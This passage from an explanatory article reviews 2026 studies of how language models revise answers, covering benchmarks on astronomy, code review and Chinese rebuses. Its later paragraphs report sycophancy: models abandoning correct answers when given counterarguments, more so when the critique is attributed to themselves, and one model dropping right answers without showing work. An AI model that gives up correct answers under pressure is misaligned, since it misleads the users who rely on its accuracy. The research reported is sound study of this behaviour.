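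Li never asked the models to review their right answers, so b is unknown and the study can't show whether self-correction would have raised or lowered accuracy. Based on the study's counts, GPT-3.5's accuracy would have stayed the same if it had changed 45 of its 332 right answers (13.6%) to wrong ones. For DeepSeek, the figure is five out of 470, or about 1%. Two of the three models were already old in 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

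### Leading models in 2026

In 2026 tests of more capable models, results have varied by model, even on the same task. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical observations, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many of its wrong answers on a second pass with no visible loss of right ones. GPT-5.4 corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

The results for programming were different. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had models review their own drafts, which helped GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex but not Claude Opus 4.7. The most likely explanation is that Claude had already done more checking before it submitted the first draft. It took 86.2 seconds per task, compared with 38.5 for GPT-5.5. A model that corrects itself while reasoning leaves fewer errors for a separate review to find, so a small gain from review does not necessarily mean that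 the model is bad at self-correction.

Visual puzzles remain difficult for models. *AhaPro* (2026) tracks how models revise their answers while solving Chinese rebuses, in which pictures stand for a phrase. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected only 3 of 99 wrong first answers and made no net gain, not counting one switch between two closely related phrases. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.6% for Qwen 3.7 Plus and from 50.3% to 55.9% for Qwen 3.8 Max.

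*Who Flips?* (2026) tested how firmly seven leading models held on to right answers when given arguments against those answers. Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they abandoned a right answer, and they did so more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself. This is a risk for any loop in which a model reads its own critique, because a mistaken critique may be especially persuasive.

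Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven leading models. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. A simple count of changed answers would not distinguish these behaviors.
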